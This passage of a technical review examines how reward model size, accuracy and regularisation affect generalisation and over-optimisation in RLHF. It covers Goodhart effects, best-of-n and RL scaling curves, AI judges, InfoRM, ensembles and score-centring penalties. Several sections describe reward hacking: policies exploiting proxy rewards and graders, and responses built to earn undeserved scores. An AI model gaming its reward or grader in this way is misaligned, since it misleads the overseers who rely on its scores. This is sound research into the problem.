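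This result shows that a larger model can be worse on a narrow kind of input that ordinary tests rarely or never contain. It is not a reversal between reward models, because the judges had not learned from a shared set of comparisons. A reward model could still have a similar weakness that does not visibly affect its average accuracy.

### A reversal in models of risky choice

The clearest reversal involves people choosing between gambles. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) compared ways of predicting certainty equivalents, the guaranteed amounts that people consider as good as a gamble. Someone who is indifferent between a guaranteed \$40 and a 50% chance of \$100 has a certainty equivalent of \$40 for that gamble.

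The simpler models were expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory, which have only a few parameters, such as how quickly the value of money diminishes or how strongly people overweight small probabilities. The flexible models were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which averages the outcomes of similar training examples. The researchers trained each model on data from one domain, such as one group of people facing one set of gambles, and tested it on that domain and on others.

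The flexible methods predicted better than the economic models within the same domain but worse across domains. Choosing between them using held-out data from the training domain would therefore have favoured the models that predicted worse in other domains. Cao and colleagues found that flexible models predicted choices better than a logistic one, which is consistent with this result because they tested the models on choices from the same source as the training data.

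For example, suppose people value money according to $u(x)=x^{0.75}$. The certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of \$100 is then about \$40, and that of a 50% chance of \$1,000 is about \$397. A researcher who fits the exponent to gambles of up to \$100 can predict both. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict \$397 if that data contains no certainty equivalent above \$100. The forest may still do better on small gambles because it can capture habits that the formula leaves out.

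This result supports the general worry about flexible models, but it is weaker evidence about the size of reward models. Expected utility theory and random forests are different kinds of model, so the comparison doesn't meet the condition that both models come from the same family. The economic models generalise because their few parameters express a theory of choice that applies to any gamble. A small language model has fewer parameters than a large one, but it doesn't contain a simpler theory of what people prefer. It has usually learned less in pretraining, which can make its predictions worse on unfamiliar prompts.

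A closer parallel would be a reward head that uses a few features chosen because people should value them in any setting, such as whether an answer is correct. It might transfer better than a head that uses thousands of features from the backbone. But a developer would still have to measure correctness on new prompts, and a larger backbone would probably measure it more accurately.

### The cases compared

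Le and colleagues reported the last case from language models, in which the larger model learned from labels the smaller one produced. Changes in accuracy in the table are in percentage points, and a dash marks a comparison with no test on familiar data.

| Case | Change in size | Familiar data | New data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 1.3B to 6.7B | Better | +4.1 | Gain |
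| Video quality (Lian and colleagues) | 1B to 8B | +2.2 | +3.8 | Gain |
| Video quality, main result | 8B to 14B | +0.1 | +0.3 | Plateau |
| Video quality, other layers | 8B to 14B | +0.02 | −1.1 | Reversal only within noise |
| Video text alignment | 8B to 14B | −0.2 | +1.8 | Gain on new data |
| Images (Wu and colleagues) | 2B to 4B | −4.0 | +2.3 | Opposite of a reversal |
| Images | 4B to 8B | +9.6 | +0.02 | Plateau on new data |
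| Images | 8B to 26B | +3.5 | +9.0 | Gain |
| InternLM2 | 7B to 20B | – | +2.6, +1.2, −4.2 | Mixed; fit unknown |
| Skywork | 8B to 27B | – | +1.3, −2.8, −9.1 | Mixed; different backbones |
| Reasoning models (Chen and colleagues) | 7B to 32B | – | +6.2 to +8.9 | Gain |
| RM-Bench (Anugraha and colleagues) | 4B to 14B | Better | +3.4 | Gain |
| Faithfulness of summaries | 4B to 8B | Probably better | −0.9 | Possible small reversal |
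| Subjective preferences (*WorldPM*) | 1.5B to 72B | – | No trend | Plateau |
| Same ranking method (Zhou and Li) | 8B to 235B | – | +11.9 | Gain; no reward training |
| HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful (Le and colleagues) | 1.7B to 8B | +0.3 | −2.6 | Reversal, but with different labels |
| Risky choices (Andrews and colleagues) | Few parameters to flexible | Better | Worse | Reversal between different kinds of model |

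## Reward model size when a policy is trained against it

The tests so far used responses that weren't written to score well on the reward model being tested. But in RLHF, the language model being trained, called the policy, learns to produce whatever scores well. A larger reward model still usually produces a better policy, but accuracy on a fixed test set can be a poor guide to which reward model will produce the best policy.

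### How selection finds overrated responses

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in 1,000 so badly that it outscores all the others, even though people would dislike it. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so test accuracy falls by at most 0.2 points. If the model gets all of those pairs wrong by a score gap of 5, they add only 0.01 nats to the log loss. But best-of-n sampling picks an overrated response whenever the sample contains one, which happens for 1% of prompts with $n=10$ and 63% with $n=1{,}000$.

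Reinforcement learning also produces high-scoring responses, but does so by making them more likely at each step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that such responses may be rare or absent in the preference data.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate two causes of the problem. They call one regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normal with mean zero, a response that scores $s$ has an average quality of

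$$s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and scoring error have equal variances, a response that scores 2 above average is only 1 better on average. Selecting harder still improves quality, but by less than the scores suggest. Quality falls only if the relationship between score and quality breaks down at high scores, which is called extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may keep rewarding longer responses after extra length has stopped helping.

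### The curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues measured both effects with a reward model in place of people, because human labels would have cost too much. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to label 90,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised the same 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

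They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n, the divergence has a formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives $d=2.4$, and picking the best of 60,000 gives only 3.2. The average gold score, measured from its starting value, closely followed these curves:

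$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d)$$

Both rise and then fall, a pattern called over-optimisation. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Setting the slopes to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ with a value of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ with a value of $\beta d$. As the proxy grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly for both methods, while $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ stayed nearly constant. In an invented example with $\alpha_{\text{RL}}=1$, lowering $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d=2.7$ to 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. A policy can therefore train for longer against a larger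 reward model before quality falls, and it reaches a higher quality.

The average curves are smooth, but individual prompts are not. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a proxy with 12 million parameters chose these answers:

| Responses sampled | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
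| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model also correctly rates the pothole above the sponge. This kind of experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so it can't detect mistakes that the two share. Gao and colleagues warn that the results might not transfer to human labels, because reward models resemble each other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also varied the amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data helped all of them, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The paper also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, even if they differ in size and amount of training data.

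Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained against a weak AI grader on medical questions. Early in training, a panel of stronger graders rejected about 39% of the credit that the weak grader newly awarded, and this share later rose by about 25 percentage points at every policy size.

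### Judges of creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a comparable experiment with judges that write their verdict as text. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as preferred. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers then trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on about 21,800 other pairs labelled by the gold evaluator.

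Some judges were trained on labelled examples to give only an answer, while others were trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing first. During training, the policy repeatedly wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and online direct preference optimisation made the chosen story more likely. The gold evaluator compared stories from different runs and stages of training, and these comparisons gave each stage an Elo rating. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

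These are the results for a policy with 4 billion parameters:

| Judge | Peak Elo | Average of best five stages |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 4B | 1488 | 1467 |
| Answer-only, 8B | 1549 | 1513 |
| Answer-only, 14B | 1719 | 1630 |
| Reasoning, 8B | 1507 | 1488 |
| Reasoning, 14B | 1451 | 1437 |

Answer-only judges kept getting more useful as they grew, even well beyond the policy's own size. In a line fitted across all the policy and judge sizes tested, doubling the size of an answer-only judge adds about 136 Elo points.

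The reasoning judges come closest to a reversal by size, since the 8B judge trained a slightly better policy than the 14B one, but this difference could easily be luck. The lead is 56 Elo points, which means an expected win rate of only 58%, and each result comes from a single training run. When Raychev and colleagues resampled the matches behind their comparisons of answer-only and reasoning judges, the 95% intervals for the differences in peak Elo were 133 to 415 points wide, and those intervals don't include variation between training runs.

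A comparison between stages of one judge's training looks more like a reversal. The researchers saved a 4B reasoning judge every 50 steps and trained policies against the saved versions. The judge's accuracy on the fixed test set kept rising, from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300. Yet the policy trained against the step-250 judge was better than the one trained against the step-300 judge. The two judges have the same size and source of training data, and differ in how long they were trained. This too is a single experiment, and it measures policy quality, whereas a reversal strictly means lower accuracy on new comparisons.

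Over-optimisation was clear in some runs. When a 4B policy trained against the fully trained 4B reasoning judge, the judge's own rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1971 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two sets of ratings come from separate tournaments, so they can't be compared with each other or with the table. Larger policies also peaked sooner against this judge, at about step 130 for the 8B policy and step 320 for the 4B one. This is consistent with the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters, because that finding used divergence instead of training steps.

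These conclusions all depend on the gold evaluator. Its 79% agreement with votes was measured on stories written by people, and nobody checked whether it still agrees with people about stories from a heavily optimised policy. It is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges. A second AI judge compared stories from the best policy trained against each kind of judge and chose the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

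In one of the answer-only runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. The gold evaluator compares only two stories at a time, so it cannot penalise a policy for opening every story identically. Readers who saw more than a few of the stories would probably penalise the repetition. Because the gains from larger judges are measured by the gold evaluator, some of them may be over-optimisation.

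### Accurate judges that train worse policies

On the fixed test set, reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size. But policies trained against answer-only judges reached a higher peak Elo in seven of eight matched settings, with an average advantage of 126 points across all eight. The two types of judge also differed in how they learned, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

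Raychev and colleagues suggest one reason why a judge's accuracy can fail to predict its usefulness in training. The effect of a wrong judgement on the policy update depends on the pair, so two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions if one errs on pairs that barely affect the policy and the other on pairs that affect it a lot. The pairs that matter for training also come from the current policy, and the test set contains none of them.

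Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) builds on several earlier findings that more accurate reward models do not necessarily yield stronger policies. According to *RewardBench 2*, it found that the spread of scores over the policy's responses also matters. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. The slope of its expected reward is $p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)$, so the policy learns 100 times more slowly from a reward model that separates the responses by 0.01 than from one that separates them by 1, although both are 100% accurate. Training methods that rescale rewards for each prompt would reduce this difference.

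How well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its usefulness depends on how hard the developer optimises against it. *RewardBench 2* used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, and their benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picks. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Policies performed significantly worse when they and the reward model came from different starting points, even if both descended from the same version of Llama 3.1. A reward model with a larger backbone from another family could therefore score higher on a benchmark and still train a worse policy.

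*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared RRM-32B, a reasoning judge with 32 billion parameters, with an ordinary Qwen3 model with 14 billion. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. When each judge supervised the training of an 8-billion-parameter policy, the policy improved under the 14B judge and collapsed under the 32B one, although its reward kept rising in both cases. The judges differ in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

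Lai and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a judge can pick the right response for a bad reason. For example, when someone is upset about a presentation, a judge might prefer the sympathetic reply because it uses bullet points, and a policy trained against that judge will learn to write bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for the 14B judge. Across the judges they tested, accuracy correlated with the quality of the resulting policy at only 0.22 to 0.38, while a score that also required sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The higher correlations are based on a handful of judges, and another AI model both wrote the reference explanations and checked the reasons against them.

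With each of three training methods, moving from an 8B to a 14B judge raised the policy's average result by 1.0 to 2.0 points. The training method could also matter more than the judge's accuracy. Training the 8B judge only to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy's average result fell from 58.1 to 57.6.

Some tests look for exploitable weaknesses in reward models without training a policy. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs containing a good response and one built to earn an undeserved score. InternLM2's 20B model did worse than several smaller models on most kinds of attack, but the smaller models the paper names come from a different family. Every model was weak in at least one category. A model with 3 billion parameters preferred the good response only 21% of the time in a category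 called hedge stripping.

### How many comparisons limit the gain

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the average gain in true reward is at most

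$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof uses the fact that the best of $m$ independent normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above average. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the other responses, so picking one of them gains nothing on average. The $K$ in the formula sets a separate limit, because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best responses even if they are known.

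For $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.01$, the data limit the gain to 3.26 with 10,000 comparisons and 3.90 with 100,000, an increase of only 20% for ten times the data. The limit set by $K$ reaches these values when $K$ is about 5.3 and 7.6 respectively, which for best-of-n means sampling about 550 or 5,400 responses. Optimising beyond these values of $K$ can't raise the overall limit, and it risks over-optimisation.

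The bound does not depend on the number of parameters and holds however the developer fits the reward model. By this argument, a larger reward model can bring the gain closer to the bound but cannot raise the bound. This assumes that the comparisons are the only source of information about rewards. But a pretrained backbone already contains a good deal of information about what people like, and can match an unfamiliar response to a similar one in the data. Larger backbones may well contain more of this information and match responses more accurately.

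Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained proxies of each size on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across the different numbers of responses sampled. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons, and this fit explained 99.2%, 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation at the three proxy sizes.

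The fit is good but doesn't strongly confirm the theory, because plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the 0.6B proxy and was statistically indistinguishable from the theory's formula. With noisy labels, $\ln M$ did slightly better at that size. The researchers fitted a separate line for each proxy size, so the percentages show that the sizes follow a similar pattern but not which size is best. They didn't test human preferences or train a policy. They used the gold model to find each peak, so a developer without one would not know when to stop.

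### What a penalty based on fit misses

AIC would have ranked the proxy reward models of Gao and colleagues in the wrong order. Its limit for 90,000 comparisons is about 62,000 parameters, and all the proxies were far larger than that. AIC would therefore have ranked the smallest first, even though larger proxies led to higher gold scores.

A better parameter count would fix part of this. If proxies with equal validation loss do hold up equally well when a policy is trained against them, an accurate estimate of validation loss would be enough to choose between sizes of the same design. But it would not have identified the better checkpoint of the 4B reasoning judge. AIC's penalty is the same at steps 250 and 300 because the number of parameters is the same, and held-out accuracy was higher at step 300, which trained the worse policy.

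An information criterion also gives one ranking of reward models, because the fit to the training comparisons doesn't depend on how hard the developer will later optimise. The best reward model can depend on this. Suppose reward model A has best-of-n coefficients $\alpha=1.0$ and $\beta=0.25$, and reward model B has $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.15$. A gives better results for samples of up to six responses, and B does for larger samples. At 100 responses, the gold scores are 1.00 for A and 1.17 for B.

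The penalty can even discourage a developer from fixing the faults that show up when the reward model is used to select responses. In the example where one response in 1,000 is badly overrated, correcting the fault would lower the log loss by 0.01 nats, which improves the fit term by 200 with 10,000 comparisons. If the correction takes 100 extra parameters, AIC's penalty also rises by 200. The two models would then have the same AIC, even though the uncorrected one picks a bad response for 63% of prompts when it chooses from 1,000 responses.

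## Penalties on what a reward model uses

Some training methods restrict how a reward model computes its scores, regardless of how many parameters it has. They are most useful if they can stop the model from relying on shortcuts such as response length, which a parameter penalty does not prevent.

Some of these restrictions don't improve accuracy on new prompts. In the invented example with two cues, the model's weights are 0.85 for quality and 1.10 for length, and it orders only 40% of pairs correctly on the new prompts. If a penalty on large weights halved both, the log loss on those prompts would fall from 0.828 to 0.717 because the model would be less overconfident, but accuracy would stay at 40% because length would still outweigh quality. Setting only the length weight to zero would raise accuracy to 70%. A lasso penalty can remove a cue, but here it would remove quality first, because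 quality predicts the training labels less well than length does.

### Fourteen weights on named qualities

A developer can avoid some shortcuts by deciding in advance what the reward model may use. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, chose 13 features, including helpfulness, factual accuracy, readability and sufficient detail. A language model rates each response from 1 to 10 on every feature, and logistic regression combines the ratings, along with the response's length:

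$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{c=1}^{14}\lambda_c\,\big(r_c(A)-r_c(B)\big)\Big)$$

Here $r_c$ is the standardised rating on feature $c$ and $\lambda_c$ is its weight. The regression also penalises large weights, with the strength of the penalty chosen by cross-validation on the training comparisons.

Go and colleagues used two raters, GPT-3.5 and the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL. They also fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL into a standard reward model, which therefore shares a backbone with one of the compositional models. To test stability, they trained two copies of each kind of model on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. They used one copy to pick the best of up to 256 responses and checked whether the other copy gave the chosen response a similar score. The compositional copies agreed much more closely than the standard ones, and the compositional models became stable with about 500 comparisons.

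In two further tests, a separate reward model supplied the training labels and served as the gold model, and Claude 2 compared each model's pick from 16 responses with a random one from the same 16:

| | GPT-3.5 rater | Flan-T5 rater | Standard, Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with gold score, HH-RLHF | 0.997 | 0.926 | 0.665 |
| Rank correlation with gold score, SHP | 0.981 | 0.928 | 0.057 |
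| Win rate, HH-RLHF | 81.0% | 74.2% | 58.8% |
| Win rate, SHP | 67.2% | 58.0% | 56.4% |

The correlation measures whether the gold score keeps rising with the model's own score as the number of sampled responses grows. The GPT-3.5 figures are not directly comparable with the others because they cover samples of at most 16 responses, as larger samples would have cost too much. On SHP, the win rates of the two Flan-T5 models differ by less than their standard errors of about 4 points.

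Most of the advantage on HH-RLHF seems to come from having a language model rate responses, rather than from combining 14 features. With helpfulness as its only feature, the Flan-T5 version still won 70.7% of the time. The choice among 16 responses then depends only on the sign of that feature's weight, so the 10,000 comparisons contribute at most one bit of information. Go and colleagues suggest that their dataset was too small for the standard model. A conventional reward model that other developers trained on more data won 82.9% of the time on HH-RLHF, slightly more than the GPT-3.5 version.

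These tests are also limited evidence about new prompts, since the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. In another test, the compositional models' scores stayed closer to those of conventional reward models trained on more data. But that data included the same datasets, so this is also indirect evidence about prompts from a new source.

AIC and BIC work as intended for a model like this. With 14 weights and 10,000 comparisons, AIC's penalty is 28 and BIC's is 129, and the true penalty should be a little lower because the regression shrinks the weights. A developer choosing between 6 features and all 14 would keep the extra eight if adding them lowered $-2\ln L$ by more than 16 under AIC, or 74 under BIC. The win rates of 75.4% for 6 features and 74.2% for 14 are too close to show which set is better.

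Neither criterion counts the billions of parameters in the rater. This is right if the developer fixes the ratings before looking at the comparisons, because AIC corrects only for what is fitted to the comparisons. AIC can then compare raters of different sizes fairly. Every version has 14 weights and so the same penalty, and the rater whose ratings best predict the labels gets the lowest score. In Go and colleagues' experiments, results improved steadily as the Flan-T5 rater grew from 80 million to 3 billion parameters. Fixed ratings are a rare case where AIC could sensibly help to choose a backbone's size, although its estimate would still apply only to comparisons from the same source as the training data.

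Choosing the features removes a shortcut only if the developer recognises it and the rater does not share it. Go and colleagues included length because it helped on SHP, and on HH-RLHF it received a positive weight with both raters. They could have left it out, but if a rater confused length with detail, length would still affect the reward through the detail rating. A feature's name is also an unreliable guide to what the model rewards. Readability had a weight of +0.18 with GPT-3.5 and −0.12 with Flan-T5, perhaps because it overlaps with other features.

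Running the method takes a lot of compute because every response needs 13 ratings, each from a separate call to the language model. Rating the 25,600 responses from one of the larger tests takes 332,800 calls.

### How many criteria to keep

Go and colleagues suggest that language models could find the relevant features as well as rate them. This would produce a learned rubric, a list of criteria that a model derives from preference data. The developer would then have to choose the number of criteria, and a penalty that counts only their weights would be too small.

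Suppose a language model proposes 100 independent criteria, none of them related to preference. The best of the 100 will typically lower $-2\ln L$ by about 7, so AIC, with a penalty of 2, would keep it. BIC's penalty of 9.2 would usually reject it but would still accept a useless criterion about one time in five. Description length can correct for this by counting the information needed to specify which criteria the developer chose. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 criteria from 100, so specifying the choice takes 18 nats, or 36 on AIC's scale, which is more than AIC's penalty of 10 for the five weights.

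If the language model writes its criteria after reading the comparisons, their wording can also fit chance patterns in the data. The developer could then add a penalty for the rubric's text. At 3 nats per token, a 100-token rubric would add 300 nats, so with 10,000 comparisons it would have to lower the average log loss by more than 0.03 nats per comparison to outweigh the penalty.

Low-rank reward models raise a similar question about people. They represent each person's preferences as a mixture of a few shared reward functions:

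$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{R}a_{uj}\,f_j(x,y)$$

Here $f_1,\dots,f_R$ are the shared functions, $a_{uj}$ is how much person $u$ cares about function $j$, and $R$ is the rank. With 14 features and 1,000 people who each judge 20 comparisons, giving everyone separate weights takes 14,000 parameters. AIC's penalty is 28,000, which is more than the total score of 27,726 for guessing by coin flip. A rank of 2 takes only 2,024 parameters. A rank of 3 adds 1,009 more, which is justified under AIC if the training log loss falls by at least 0.05 per comparison, and under BIC if it falls by at least 0.25.

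Both thresholds are doubtful because each new person adds parameters, so $k$ grows with the data. If the rank is higher than necessary, the model is also singular, like a low-rank adapter. The shared functions could still be shortcuts. For example, if most people's labels favour length, one of the functions will probably measure length.

### Charging for information about the text

Instead of naming the permitted features, a developer can limit how much information about the text reaches the score. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, do this with an information bottleneck. The reward model compresses each response $X$ into a short random vector $S$ and computes the score from $S$ alone. If $Y$ is the preference label, training aims to maximise

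$$I(S;Y)-\beta\,I(X;S\mid Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of nats that one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards information that predicts the label. The second penalises information about the text that doesn't help to predict it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Neither term can be computed exactly for text, so Miao and colleagues minimise a loss based on a bound:

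$$-\ln\sigma\big(g(s^+)-g(s^-)\big)+\beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(S\mid x^+)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(S\mid x^-)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big)\Big]$$

The network $g$ turns the vector into a score, and each entry of the vector is a normal variable whose mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\nu$ depend on the text. An entry adds $\frac12(\mu^2+\nu^2-1-\ln\nu^2)$ nats to the penalty. If $\mu=0$ and $\nu=1$ for every text, the entry is noise and adds nothing. If the entry has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for some response, it adds 0.82 nats for that response. The score can therefore use a feature only if the feature's benefit to prediction exceeds what it adds to the penalty.

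The bottleneck should discourage memorising mislabelled comparisons, because telling one comparison apart from 9,999 others can take up to 9.2 nats, which is a lot of information to keep for a single label. But a shortcut that predicts the training labels counts as relevant information. In the two-cue example, length provides 0.131 nats about the label and quality only 0.082, while each requires the same amount of information about the text, so the model should drop quality first as $\beta$ increases. A model that uses only length would still get 40% of the new comparisons right, but its log loss on them would be 0.947, worse than the original 0.828.

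Real text can be an easier case than this. Miao and colleagues give the example of annotators who prefer detailed answers and a reward model that learns to give long ones higher scores. If the model can measure detail directly, length adds little information about the annotators' preferences, and the bottleneck can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If detail is hard to measure, using length may incur a smaller penalty, and the model may keep relying on it.

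In one experiment, Miao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label responses and flipped 25% of the labels. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against reward models with and without the bottleneck. The gold score eventually fell with a standard reward model but kept rising with the bottleneck. When the policy trained on prompts from another source, results deteriorated sharply with the standard model but stayed fairly stable with the bottleneck. Adding the bottleneck improved results more than enlarging the reward model from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, though larger reward models with a bottleneck also did better than smaller ones.

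A second experiment used real human preferences and 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 compared responses from a policy trained with the bottleneck against those of policies trained in other ways. AlpacaFarm supplied the new prompts, and the remaining comparisons were ties:

| Opponent's reward model | Helpfulness prompts, wins and losses | New prompts, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5% to 12.0% | 45.1% to 23.5% |
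| Standard, with a KL penalty on the policy | 49.0% to 19.5% | 38.5% to 26.3% |
| Ensemble | 43.1% to 23.8% | 37.3% to 24.9% |
| Averaged weights | 41.1% to 25.5% | 30.3% to 29.2% |

The bottleneck led every opponent, but all of its leads were smaller on new prompts. Its lead over the standard model fell from 42.5 points to 21.6, and its lead over averaged weights almost disappeared. If the bottleneck mainly removed shortcuts that fail on new prompts, we might have expected its lead to grow on them. These comparisons are between policies, though, so the policy's own training could account for some of the change. Miao and colleagues also cite a theoretical bound on generalisation error, but it assumes that new data come from the training distribution.

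The bottleneck adds little computation, but $\beta$ is hard to choose without a gold model. Miao and colleagues found that over-optimised responses tend to be outliers in the compressed space, so a developer can compare settings by how far the policy's responses drift from its original ones. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), which develops the method further, measures this drift with the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the original responses vary less. Measuring drift helps to detect a failing reward model, but it does not identify the shortcut.

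### Averaging several reward models

The ensemble in Miao and colleagues' comparison combines the average score from several reward models with a penalty for disagreement:

$$r(x,y)=\operatorname{mean}_m r_m(x,y)-c\,\operatorname{Var}_m r_m(x,y)$$

Suppose three models score one response 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a second response 4.0, 3.5 and 0.6. The second has the higher average, 2.7 against 2.0. With $c=0.5$, the penalty for disagreement lowers the second response's score to about 1.6, so the first ranks higher.

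This works well against errors that differ between models, but not against a shortcut they have all learned. If all three models overrate a padded answer by the same amount, the variance is zero and so is the penalty. In the two-cue example, every model trained on enough data gives length a weight close to 1.10, so the average is too. Using backbones with different pretraining should help, since *Helping or Herding?* found that such models agree less on unfamiliar data.

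Weight averaging trains several reward models and then averages their parameters to make one. This gives the same scores as averaging the models' outputs in an ensemble when the models are linear heads on the same frozen backbone, but the scores can differ when the networks are fine-tuned. Both methods require training every model, but an ensemble of five takes five times as much computation to score a response as the weight-averaged model.

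Under AIC, five heads with 100 features each would count as 500 parameters if the developer kept them separate and as 100 after averaging, even though the predictions are identical. Miao and colleagues' results suggest that averaging and the bottleneck fix partly different errors. On the new prompts, a policy trained with both won 37.9% of comparisons against one trained with weight averaging alone and lost 21.1%.

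### Centring the scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace poor generalisation to the size of the backbone's vectors. For a linear head with weights $w$, the gap between two scores is

$$r^+-r^-=\lVert w\rVert\;\lVert h^+-h^-\rVert\,\cos\psi$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the vectors for the two responses and $\psi$ is the angle between their difference and $w$. Training on log loss tends to widen this gap. Hong and colleagues found that $\lVert w\rVert$ barely changed, so the gap widened partly because the vectors moved further apart. The lengths of the vectors became more spread out, and on unfamiliar text they were erratic.

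Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty on the average score in each batch of $B$ comparisons:

$$\lambda\Big(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(r_i^++r_i^-\big)\Big)^2$$

Hong and colleagues say this penalty restrains scores of extreme magnitude, but it does so only indirectly, because it acts on the average score. If every chosen response scores 10 and every rejected one −10, the average is zero and there is no penalty. Comparisons between responses leave the average undetermined, and the penalty pushes it towards zero. Because their reward head has no added constant, training can change the average only by changing $w$ or the backbone's vectors, which may be how the penalty affects the spread of those vectors.

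They tested the penalty on UltraFeedback, with another reward model supplying the labels. The familiar test used new responses to the training prompts from the same group of language models. The harder test used held-out prompts and responses from other language models. Hong and colleagues report a rank correlation for the harder test, which converts to these accuracies if there are no ties:

| Backbone | Familiar: standard | Familiar: with penalty | Harder: standard | Harder: with penalty |
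|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 81.3% | 81.3% | 75.3% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 84.2% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 84.8% | 84.9% | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 85.0% | 85.4% | 79.4% | 80.5% |

The penalty improved accuracy on the harder test by up to 1.2 points, and it helped the larger model in each family more. A larger backbone helped more than the penalty, at least for Llama, where going from 1 to 3 billion parameters added 5.1 points without the penalty.

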